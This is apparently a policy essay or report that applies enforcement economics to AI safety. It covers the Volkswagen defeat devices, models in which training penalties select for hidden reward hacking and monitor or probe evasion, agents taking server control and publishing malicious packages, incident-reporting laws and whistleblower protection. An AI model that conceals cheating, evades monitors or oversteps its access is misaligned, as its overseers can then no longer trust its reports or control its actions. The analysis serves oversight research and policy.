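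### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen hid a violation from American regulators for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that the company's engineers began designing a new diesel engine in 2006, but realised that they couldn't meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, and still attract enough customers. So they used software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions controls at other times. The cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road, and Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

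Some of the cars developed hardware failures around 2012, and engineers suspected the software was the cause. Prosecutors allege that two managers responded by encouraging further concealment. In 2014 the company refined the software and installed the new version in existing cars, telling customers and regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions. By then an honest repair would probably have meant admitting to years of violations, so the penalty for cheating gave the company a reason to continue.

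The official checks had little chance of exposing this. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither the tests manufacturers must perform on cars already in use nor the Environmental Protection Agency's own laboratory tests showed a problem. The agency tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, but testing thousands in the same way would not have helped much, because the software was designed to pass those tests.

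The evidence came from road tests in California. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars fitted with portable equipment that measured their exhaust. One car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both met the limit in a state laboratory. The study called them only Vehicles A and B, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both were Volkswagens.

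Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and said their conclusions applied only to the three cars. The third car met the emissions limit on most routes but exceeded it by a factor of about 10 on a hilly rural one. Yacobucci adds that other researchers had found diesel cars with excessive emissions on the road, but at that time only Volkswagen had been accused of using software to cheat. A gap between laboratory and road emissions was therefore a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove fraud.

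Regulators spent more than 18 months asking Volkswagen to explain the gap, and employees kept offering innocent technical explanations. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015. Even after that, employees deleted files and other evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* credits the company with telling prosecutors about the deletions and recovering large portions of the documents.

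Volkswagen's American settlements came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. If the people involved had expected a penalty near that size, even a 10% chance of exposure would have meant an expected cost of $3,400 per car. But they had reason to expect a much smaller one, because in 1998 Honda had settled a similar case for $267 million and Ford for $7.8 million.

The law also punished the cover-up. Obstruction added three points to the company's culpability score under federal sentencing guidelines, which raised the minimum of its criminal fine range by a quarter, from about $13.7 billion to $17.1 billion. A discount for cooperation and an $11 billion credit for other settlements reduced the fine to $2.8 billion. The prospect of extra punishment did not stop employees from deleting files, although more might have done so without it.

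Volkswagen also had to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it. This is close to what Sanchirico recommends, because software that recognises a laboratory test helps a company much less if regulators also see measurements from the road.

### AI systems penalised in training

Developers can create the same incentive when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many behaviours, and training makes the rewarded ones more common. If training penalises only the cheating that a monitor detects, less visible cheating can become more common, even if the model never reasons about the monitor.

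In *Fixed or just hidden?*, published in November 2026, the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg models when this happens. An agent receives tasks, some of which nobody can solve honestly. On each task it can do one of four things:

- work honestly
- cheat openly
- cheat in a way that the monitor is less likely to detect
- report that the task can't be solved

Completing a task earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task lowers the payoff by *e*, cheating lowers it by *k*, and concealing the cheating lowers it by a further *c*. The monitor detects open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with a lower probability *d*ₖ. Under the penalty, detected cheating earns no reward. The last two columns use illustrative values from the paper, *e* = 0.05, *k* = 0.01, *c* = 0.02, *d*ₒ = 0.9 and *d*ₖ = 0.1.

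| Action | Payoff before the penalty | Payoff under the penalty | Example before | Example after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 1 − *e* | 1 − *e* | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Honest work, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 1 − *k* | 1 − *d*ₒ − *k* | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − *c* − *k* | 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k* | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the penalty, open cheating pays best on every task. Under the penalty, concealed cheating pays more than open cheating if

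*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*

The developer's rule also applies here, with the lost reward as the fine. In the example, the detection gap is 0.8 and hiding lowers the payoff by only 0.02, so concealed cheating replaces open cheating wherever cheating is still worthwhile.

On a solvable task, it no longer does. Honest work earns 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.87, so the penalty restores honesty. But on an unsolvable task, honest work earns nothing. If concealed cheating beats open cheating, the penalty removes cheating there only if concealed cheating also earns less than nothing, which requires

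*d*ₖ > 1 − *c* − *k*

In the example, the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating. If several monitors each caught 10% of it independently of the others, it would take 34 of them to reach 97%. If they all shared a blind spot that covered 5% of concealed cheating, they could not reach 97% however many were used.

An agent often doesn't know whether it can solve a task. If it assigns probability *w* to the task being unsolvable, honest work has an expected payoff of (1 − *w*) × 0.95. This falls below the 0.87 payoff from hidden cheating once *w* exceeds about 0.08. So an agent with only a modest doubt expects to do better by cheating and hiding the cheating, even on a task that turns out to be solvable.

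Such doubts may be common in difficult tests. The test behind the July 2026 incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. However, Hochberg doesn't think the incident shows that training had selected for concealment.

A developer may not notice concealed cheating for a while, because it is rare at first and takes time to spread. In one set of simulations, 30% of tasks were unsolvable and the agent had no way to tell which. The penalty first made the agent honest on almost every task, but concealed cheating later took over. The early improvement was real, but a developer that stopped checking at that point would have missed its reversal.

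Larger penalties can work in this model, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour. If the monitor never flags honest behaviour, a penalty of more than 8.7 times the reward makes concealed cheating less rewarding than giving up on unsolvable tasks. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes, the penalty must exceed 17.4 times the reward. If it wrongly flags 10%, no penalty works, because the monitor then flags honest behaviour as often as concealed cheating.

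### Removing the reward or rewarding honest reports

Hochberg compares the penalty with two alternatives. A developer can remove the reward for all cheating, for example by repairing the faulty test that cheating exploits. Or it can keep the penalty and also reward the agent for honestly reporting that it can't solve a task. The developer then checks some of the reports and gives no reward for false ones.

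The table shows the best action in each case, using the same example values. A correct report earns 1, and the developer checks 20% of reports.

| Agent's belief about the task | Penalise detected cheating | Remove the reward for cheating | Penalise cheating and reward reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly solvable | Honest work (0.95) | Honest work (0.95) | Honest work (0.95) |
| 20% chance of being unsolvable | Concealed cheating (0.87) | Honest work (0.76) | Concealed cheating (0.87) |
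| Certainly unsolvable | Concealed cheating (0.87) | Giving up (0) | Report (1) |

Removing the reward for cheating works best in the model, because cheating then has a negative payoff whether or not the monitor detects it, and the agent gains nothing by hiding it. But developers usually repair only the flaws their monitors reveal, so cheating that exploits other flaws is still rewarded. Repair, like penalties, can therefore select for less visible cheating.

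Rewarding reports has the opposite weakness, because an agent might report tasks it could have solved. With no checks, a report would earn 1 and honest work 0.95, so the agent would report everything. Checking more than 5% of reports stops it from reporting tasks it knows it can solve, but also discourages reporting when the agent is unsure, since its report might be wrong. If 20% of reports are checked, concealed cheating remains the best choice when the agent thinks the task has between about an 8% and 35% chance of being unsolvable.

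A checking rate of about 14% would eliminate concealed cheating in the example without encouraging more false reports than necessary. But the right rate depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer can't learn from the monitor's alarms. Even at the right rate, the agent reports every task it has more than a small doubt about, including some it could have solved.

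The timing of the reward also seems to matter. Hochberg simulated a single small neural network that handled both kinds of task. When he introduced the penalty and the reward for reports together, 50 of 100 runs still ended in concealed cheating, as did all 50 runs that used Adam, a common training algorithm. When he rewarded reports before introducing the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting. The order may matter because training on solvable tasks, where reports are false, discourages reports in general before the network has learned when they are useful.

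Hochberg notes that OpenAI is trying a version of this. Since the July incident, it has been expanding the automated graders that score its models so that a model also earns credit for recognising that a task is broken, asking what the task means or stopping without doing damage. When its separate misalignment monitors flag behaviour, OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged, because penalising that behaviour might teach models to hide it. Ozer and Nti's programming experiment also gives some reason for optimism. Their agents stopped cheating when told to report conflicts, although the experiment changed the agents' instructions, not their training.

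### Comparing two monitors

After a penalty, the monitor's alarms can fall either because the agent has stopped cheating or because it has started hiding it. To distinguish the two, Hochberg proposes a second monitor that the developer never uses in training or to choose between versions of the model. Let *κ* be the share of episodes with concealed cheating and *d*ₖ′ the probability that the second monitor detects it. If the monitors are equally good at detecting open cheating and neither raises false alarms, the expected difference between the shares of episodes they flag is

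(*d*ₖ′ − *d*ₖ) × *κ*

Suppose 30% of episodes contain concealed cheating, and no open cheating remains. The training monitor detects 10% of the concealed cheating and the second monitor detects 60%, so they flag 3% and 18% of all episodes. If the agent had stopped cheating, neither monitor would flag any. About 50 episodes give the test an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If only 0.3% of episodes contained concealed cheating, the test would need nearly 5,000 episodes for the same chance.

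The road measurements of Volkswagen's cars worked in much the same way. Comparing monitors can fail, however, if the system recognises the second monitor and behaves well for it too, as Volkswagen's cars did when they recognised laboratory tests. The computer scientist Charles Ofria saw similar behaviour in digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He tested them separately and eliminated those that had begun to copy themselves faster than their parents, and the survivors evolved to recognise the test and pause their copying.

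The monitors can also agree because they both miss the same cheating. If a model learns to evade the training monitor in a way that also fools the second one, both will flag few episodes while the cheating continues. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the monitors use different kinds of information.

Disagreement between the monitors can also be misleading. Suppose an agent never cheats, but the training monitor wrongly flags 1% of episodes and the second monitor 4%. Using the detection rates above, a developer that ignored false alarms would conclude that 6% of episodes contained concealed cheating. The developer needs to measure both monitors' error rates on episodes where it already knows whether the agent cheated. Even a real difference between the monitors wouldn't show that the penalty caused the concealment, because models sometimes hide what they are doing without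 a penalty.

### Evidence from real training runs

Hochberg lists nine published experiments in which researchers trained or selected AI models or digital organisms against detected misbehaviour. The results broadly fit his model. In one experiment, language models trained with a weak lie detector learned to evade it and deceived in more than 85% of their responses, while a more accurate detector led to honest responses. But none of the experiments measured the costs and detection rates that his conditions depend on.

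He also reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which trained two small language models to write code. The models earned a reward for passing one visible test, while other tests stayed hidden. Training also penalised the models using a probe, a tool that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The runs differed in how strong the penalty was and how closely training kept each model to its original behaviour.

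A low probe score can mislead a developer who uses it to choose a model. Hochberg selected the 119 runs whose average score was at most 0.1. In 75 of them (63%), the share of solutions that passed the visible test was more than 10 percentage points higher than the share that passed all the tests. Among all 266 runs, only 150 (56%) had a gap that large, so picking runs by their low scores was slightly worse than picking at random.

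A second check applied the same probe to the same text, but used the original model's internal activity instead of the trained model's. This ruled out 52 of the 119 runs, including 42 with gaps above 10 points. Of the remaining 67, 33 still had gaps above 10 points, including 19 with gaps above 30.

The cut-off of 0.1 was part of the problem. For two of the three probes used in training, it excluded all the runs that had stayed closest to the original model, which had small gaps. The second check did much better when Hochberg set a separate cut-off for each model and probe. Of the 212 runs compared, 90 had gaps above 30 points, but of the 100 that passed the second check, only 21 had gaps that large. He chose these cut-offs after seeing the data, so the check might do less well on a new set of runs.

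The relationship between penalties and behaviour is more encouraging:

| Strength of the penalty | Runs | Runs with a gap above 30 points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 46 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 31 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 13 | 14% |

Large gaps were less frequent at higher penalties. The gap depends on whether the code passes the tests, so a model could not lower it just by fooling the probe. The drop is therefore evidence against the view that stronger penalties mainly teach models to hide. The enforcement model allows for this result, since a penalty restores honest work on tasks the agent expects to solve, and a large enough fine can do the same on other tasks.

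A gap is an imperfect measure of cheating, though, because honest mistakes can produce one and a model that fails every test has none. In the 67 runs that passed both checks with the original cut-off, the median share of solutions that passed all the tests was only 43%. The project also applied its penalties throughout training, while Hochberg's model concerns a penalty that a developer adds after discovering a problem.

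Within the model, the two conditions for concealment follow exactly from the payoffs. It remains untested, including by the 266 runs, whether the training of large language models has such payoffs, whether concealment spreads mainly on tasks that an agent doubts it can solve, and whether rewarding reports would displace concealment. The model gives every act of cheating the same harm, so it can explain why detected cheating might fall faster than actual cheating, but not why the most damaging failures would be the best hidden.

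To find out whether penalties lead to compliance or hiding, researchers would need to know what happened after real penalties, and developers hold nearly all of that evidence. Hochberg wants developers to report each incident to an independent body, including how long detection took, whether the fix penalised the behaviour or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor later confirmed that the behaviour had stopped. Details of the monitors would have to stay confidential, because a model that read them could learn what to avoid.

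## Reporting duties, leniency and insiders

A developer that reports its failures to an independent body, as Hochberg suggests, may be handing over evidence against itself. Governments can lower the penalty for developers that come forward, or make reporting compulsory. They can also turn to employees, who may know what happened and don't always share their company's interest in keeping it quiet.

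### When confessing pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add confession to the basic model. A violator can admit the violation and pay a reduced penalty *r*, or stay silent and face the full fine *f* with probability *p*. If it is neutral about risk, it confesses when

*r* ≤ *pf*

If *r* equals *pf*, confessing costs as much on average as staying silent, so the offer doesn't make the violation more attractive. But it saves the authority money. Suppose 40 of 100 developers have broken a rule and the authority inspects 20 of the 100. If all 40 confess, the authority needs to inspect only 12 of the other 60 to keep their chance of inspection at 20%.

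A violator needs a discount of *f* − *pf*, or *f*(1 − *p*), which is a larger share of the fine when detection is less likely. The table applies this to the three classes of violation, with a maximum fine of 500. For class C, the violation here is the neglect of security that led to the failure, because a developer that reports a failure promptly hasn't concealed it.

| Class | Harm each | Chance of detection | Most a developer would pay to confess | Discount needed |
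|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe outputs | 1 | 0.8 | 400 | 20% |
| B: skipped or misreported tests | 30 | 0.3 | 150 | 70% |
| C: containment or security failure | 1,000 | 0.05 | 25 | 95% |

The authority can charge 400 for a confession to 1 unit of harm, but only 25 for a confession to 1,000 units. The discount doesn't cause the low penalty for the security failure, since a developer that stayed silent would also expect to pay 25. If the fine were 20,000, the same 95% discount would leave a penalty of 1,000, equal to the harm.

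The discount does make the worst violations cheaper when the authority misjudges *p*. If it thinks detection might be four percentage points less likely than in the table, then to be sure of a confession it has to cut the penalty from 400 to 380 for class A and from 25 to 5 for class C. If the table's estimate was right, a developer that confesses to a class C violation pays a fifth of what it would have expected to pay without the offer.

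Leniency also can't replace inspections. A developer that gains 100 won't confess and pay a penalty of 100 unless it has a 20% chance of being caught if it stays silent, the same chance the authority needed without confessions.

A developer might also confess to something small to avoid a search that would find something big. Kaplow and Shavell find that the authority should inspect most often those who report nothing, less often those who confess to minor violations, and never those who confess to the worst violation, because they have nothing worse to hide. Suppose the penalties for confessing are 1, 30 and 100 for the three classes, and an inspection finds everything. The authority then has to inspect 20% of the developers that report nothing and about 15% of those that admit to a skipped test. If an inspection finds a neglected security system only a quarter of the time, those rates rise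 to 80% and about 60%.

When investigators know about a harm and are looking for the culprit, the penalty reduction for confessing should shrink as they gather evidence, from a large one when they have almost none to a small one when they are about to make an arrest. By this reasoning, OpenAI deserved little credit for disclosing the July attack five days after Hugging Face did, but would have deserved a lot if it had reported the agents' message board in May.

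Kaplow and Shavell also consider why some violators don't report themselves. The discount may be too small, or the violator may know that it is unusually hard to catch. It may also not know that it has done anything wrong. No discount, therefore, will lead a developer to report a silent failure that it hasn't noticed.

### Can leniency make misconduct more profitable?

*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) argues that discounts on fines for companies that confess can backfire when the fines are too low to deter misconduct. In their model, a company chooses how much harmful activity to carry on and when, if ever, to confess. A discount may end the misconduct sooner, but it also makes each month of misconduct more profitable, so the company does more of it.

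In their main example, the authority has a 40% chance of discovering the misconduct in each period. The table shows the total expected harm.

| Fine as a share of the profit from misconduct | No discount | 50% discount for confessing | 90% discount for confessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| One-third | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| One-sixth | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

With the largest fine and a 50% discount, the company plans from the start to confess in the third period, and until then it does nearly three times as much of the harmful activity. Discounts reduce harm slightly when fines are very low, but raising the fine reduces it far more. If the company has only one opportunity for misconduct, a discount never reduces the harm, because there is no later misconduct for a confession to stop.

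This seems to contradict Kaplow and Shavell, who found that confession need not weaken deterrence. The difference comes mainly from how the two models treat detection. Admati and colleagues assume that the misconduct continues until someone discovers it or the company confesses, and that the fine then covers all past profits. A silent company will pay the full fine sooner or later, so a 50% discount lets a company that confesses pay less than it otherwise would. Kaplow and Shavell consider a violation that the authority may never discover, and they set the discount to match the chance that it won't.

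A containment failure whose logs disappear after 90 days is closer to Kaplow and Shavell's case, while years of neglected security are closer to the one Admati and colleagues study. They also leave out the cost of enforcement, which is the main saving from confessions, and assume that the company chooses its misconduct. A developer can't plan an accident to benefit from a reduced penalty for confessing, but the reduction might lead it to take less care to prevent one.

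Requirements work better than rewards in their results. In a related example, a company adopts a compliance programme that raises the chance of detection from 40% to 60% in return for a 40% discount on fines. Expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7, but it would fall to 5.1 if the law required the programme without a discount. This calculation assumes that the company obeys, but a duty to report failures that nobody else knows about is easy to break.

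American prosecutors have been offering larger discounts. Admati and colleagues report that in May 2025 the Justice Department promised not to charge companies that report themselves, cooperate fully and repair the damage. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan have since offered leniency even when whistleblowers or the press had already exposed the fraud. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, such a company would get almost no discount, because its chance of getting caught is already close to 100%.

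### What the law requires developers to report

California, New York and the European Union all have reporting rules for advanced AI. California's has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

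- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

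Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments to New York's RAISE Act, due in January, bring it into line with California's law and let the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. The text reproduced by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, also uses the term "critical safety incident", so the events that trigger a report are probably much the same, but the deadline is different. Developers will have 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

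The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the companies behind the largest models two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one where a model copies its own weights out of the company.

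Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether triggers like these would catch the incidents they are meant for. They designed eight criteria, based partly on rules in public health and finance, and tested which of ten incidents the criteria would escalate. They then compared the results with the American and European laws. The table extends that comparison to three cases.

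| Case | California, and probably New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss: an agent invents people to get malicious code into public software, and the maintainer refuses it | No, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived the maintainer, not its developer | No, because it caused no serious harm |
| Failure inside a company: agents take administrator control of a server | Only if they deceived the developer and materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not under the Act, possibly under the Code as a cybersecurity breach |
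| Slowly accumulating harm: a chatbot worsens many users' mental illness | Probably not, because the harm doesn't come from a single incident | Only for individual users who suffer serious harm |

The near miss comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid also describe an incident that went further, in which a Claude model that had been told it had no internet access published a malicious software package, and 15 machines installed it. Neither American law would clearly require a report of this incident, since nobody died or was injured.

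Gomez and colleagues would fix this with a short list of events that developers must always report, however much harm they cause. They take the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. The list includes help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of the developer's control, and would cover most class C failures. OpenAI would have had to report the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, a number that a government office could manage.

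The length of the reporting deadline also matters. On July 5, OpenAI found signs that agents had taken administrator control of its server. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's 15-day deadline on July 20, a week after the attack ended. An early report might not have prevented the attack, but someone outside OpenAI could have asked why the company had restarted its tests.

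California separately requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised totals once a year from 2027, so a company can report a failure without the public learning its name.

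Harms that accumulate are the hardest to fit into rules about incidents. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but no single image would come near California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with EU rules that require banks to add together computer failures with the same cause.

They write that both the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots met the severity test once they had grouped the cases. But that test requires a severity of at least 4 out of 5, and they also write that neither incident scored above 3 in any category. The conclusion that grouping helps is still plausible, but the scoring doesn't establish it.

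For harms with no clear beginning, one proposal is for developers to measure continuously how often they occur and report any unusual rise. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. A rule based on changes would miss a harm that was common from the start, so a regulator would also need a fixed limit. Someone other than the developer should set that limit, because a developer could choose one it will never exceed.

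### Why insiders matter most for hidden failures

All these duties depend on the company's willingness to obey them, unless someone else can reveal a breach. If ten employees know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will. The table adds this to inspectors' chance of finding the violation.

| Class | Inspectors alone | Inspectors and ten employees | Inspectors and three employees |
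|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe outputs | 80% | 84% | 81% |
| C: containment or security failure | 5% | 22% | 11% |

Employees add little to the detection of unsafe outputs, because users can already see those outputs. For a containment failure, ten employees who know about it raise the chance of detection above the 20% needed to deter a developer that gains 100, but three do not. A company can therefore make detection less likely by telling fewer people, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

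Assuming that insiders decide independently whether to speak out overstates the chance that at least one will. Colleagues share the same managers and fears, so if one stays silent, the others probably will too. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet bioweapons programme. If each had independently had even a 0.1% chance of speaking out, the programme's exposure would have been almost certain.

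Outside researchers can do some of the same work for public models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or facing legal action. It discusses a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith, like the one security researchers have. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for one in an open letter in March 2024. A safe harbour would do little about failures of internal models, which outsiders can't test.

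### What 30 whistleblowers had in common

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, so a report could prevent further harm as well as lead to a penalty.

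Half of the whistleblowers first raised the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and about half damaged their careers. Beri and Baker give ranges where their sources were incomplete. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge.

The sample includes only whistleblowers whose stories became famous, so it can't show what distinguishes them from colleagues who kept quiet, or how often employers punish less prominent whistleblowers. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. The study is better evidence that employees will sometimes report serious wrongdoing even when they suffer greatly for it than of how often they do.

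### Paying for information

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which pays between 10% and 30%. Money motivated at least 27% of the people in their sample, although few of them could have claimed an official reward. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report.

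They suggest paying more than 30% of the fine in AI, where whistleblowers may give up very large salaries. Even that may not be enough if fines are small. An engineer who would lose $3 million in future pay by reporting, and who sees an even chance of a fine, would break even on average with a 30% reward only if the fine was at least $20 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would produce a reward of just $300,000. A percentage therefore works much better where the law allows large fines. A fixed payment from public funds could avoid the problem.

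Rewards may attract false reports. In its 2024 financial year, the commission received about 25,000 tips and paid 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage as long as they don't lead to penalties, since companies lose their reason to obey the law only if they expect to be punished whether or not they obey it. They are right about deterrence, but somebody still has to read the tips, and critics consider the commission's 30 to 50 readers far too few.

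Money might also crowd out the moral motives that most of these whistleblowers had, though the experimental evidence on this conflicts. A reward that grows with the fine could tempt an employee to wait until the harm is larger. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks, which seems reasonable for violations that only insiders can see. Their conclusion is less clearly right for unsafe public outputs, where rewards would mostly buy information that users already have.

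Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. An engineer who disabled a monitor on a manager's orders may care more about avoiding prosecution than about a reward, so leniency for individuals could matter as much as leniency for companies.

### Hiding who reported

Keeping a whistleblower's name secret may not protect them. If an auditor visits a company a week after an employee reports a problem, and only four people knew about it, the company has a short list of suspects. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes adding randomness to the auditor's choice of company, so that an audit might have happened without any report.

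Their guarantee is that a report from a particular employee changes the probability of any pattern of audits by at most a number *δ*. This limits what the company can learn from watching the audits. If *δ* is 0.1 and the company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the employee reported it, the audits can raise its chance of guessing correctly to at most 55%.

The simplest method is to audit a random company most of the time and the most-reported company otherwise. Richter and Kusner prove that this is hardly better than choosing at random every time. With ten companies and *δ* at 0.1, the method picks the most-reported company at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice.

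They do better by adding random noise to the number of reports about each company and auditing the one with the highest noisy total. The noise hides a single report but not a large difference. By their formula, with two companies, 100 planned audits and *δ* at 0.1, the company with more reports gets the first audit about 54% of the time if it leads by one report, 87% if it leads by ten and 99% if it leads by 20.

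This works poorly for the failures where insiders are most needed. If only three people know about a containment failure, the auditor may receive one report at most. Under the guarantee, that report can't raise the chance of an audit by more than 10 percentage points, because a larger increase could let the company learn something from the audit. Increasing *δ* would make the report more effective but protect the employee less.

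Routine inspections of every developer might hide a report better. The inspector would come anyway, and could use the report to decide which logs to read. The company might still guess something from the inspector's questions, so the inspector would also have to ask for many other records.

Richter and Kusner tested their method only in simulations. It assumes that the auditor keeps the reports secret, and its protection weakens each time the same person files another report. It also doesn't protect employees from a company that checks who opened a particular file.

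### Whistleblower protection in the United States and Europe

Bommasani and colleagues identified a gap in American whistleblower protections, which often cover only reports of illegal conduct. A developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy may have done something dangerous without breaking any law.

SB 53 partly closes this gap in California by making it illegal for large developers to break their own safety frameworks. The law forbids retaliation against employees who report such violations, or who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

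The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may have to rely on more general laws. It applies to reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not to reports made to journalists or private evaluators.

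Federal law offers whistleblowers less protection specific to AI. Senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the wider federal debate about AI rules as stalled. An employee who reports securities fraud at an AI company can use the financial whistleblower laws, which also offer rewards, but many safety failures don't involve defrauding investors.

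The EU protects a wider range of people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, requires confidential reporting channels and forbids retaliation. The AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of it. An employee who reports a dangerous near miss may still lack protection if the Act didn't prohibit what the company did.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

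On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

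The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. A company can have a legitimate confidentiality rule and enforce it more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To tell whether OpenAI did this, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it. METR isn't one of the recipients listed in SB 53, so the law might not protect even a well-founded warning to it.

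The effect on other employees depends on what they believe, whichever account is right. A confidential survey of staff would be better evidence of this than the researchers' letter, which expresses a fear but doesn't measure anything. Even a fairly small change in employees' willingness to report could matter. If each of the ten employees in the earlier example became half as likely to report a containment failure, the total chance of detection would fall from 22% to 14%, and a developer that gains 100 from silence would again have a reason to keep quiet.

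## Safety rules that apply before any harm is found

If the chance of detecting a hidden containment failure is 14%, a fine must exceed about 710 to outweigh a gain of 100, and the law may not allow one that large. A government can also try to prevent the failure with rules that apply whether or not anyone is hurt. It could make developers test a model before using it or keep their agents' logs. Developers can break these rules in secret too, so the rules help most when a breach is easier to find than the failure it could lead to.

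### Liability after harm or regulation before it

Liability makes a company pay for harm after causing it, while safety regulation requires it to take certain precautions in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two on four factors. The table applies these factors to unsafe outputs that users see (class A) and unreported containment or security failures (class C).

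| Factor | Class A | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | The developer, and users notice much of the harm | Mostly the developer, though it may not know how often other developers fail |
| Ability to pay | Usually enough | Far too little for a disaster |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Low for a serious injury, high for a trivial one | High, unless the failure visibly harms an outsider |
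| Administrative cost | Liability costs little until somebody sues | Regulation costs money every year, even if nothing goes wrong |

Knowledge usually favours liability. A developer knows its own systems better than a regulator does, so if it has to pay for harm, it can choose precautions that suit its own risks. But it has less reason to take them if it might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this into a formula. If a company spends *x* on care, *a*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *h* the harm, *q* the chance of a lawsuit and *y* the company's assets, it chooses *x* to minimise

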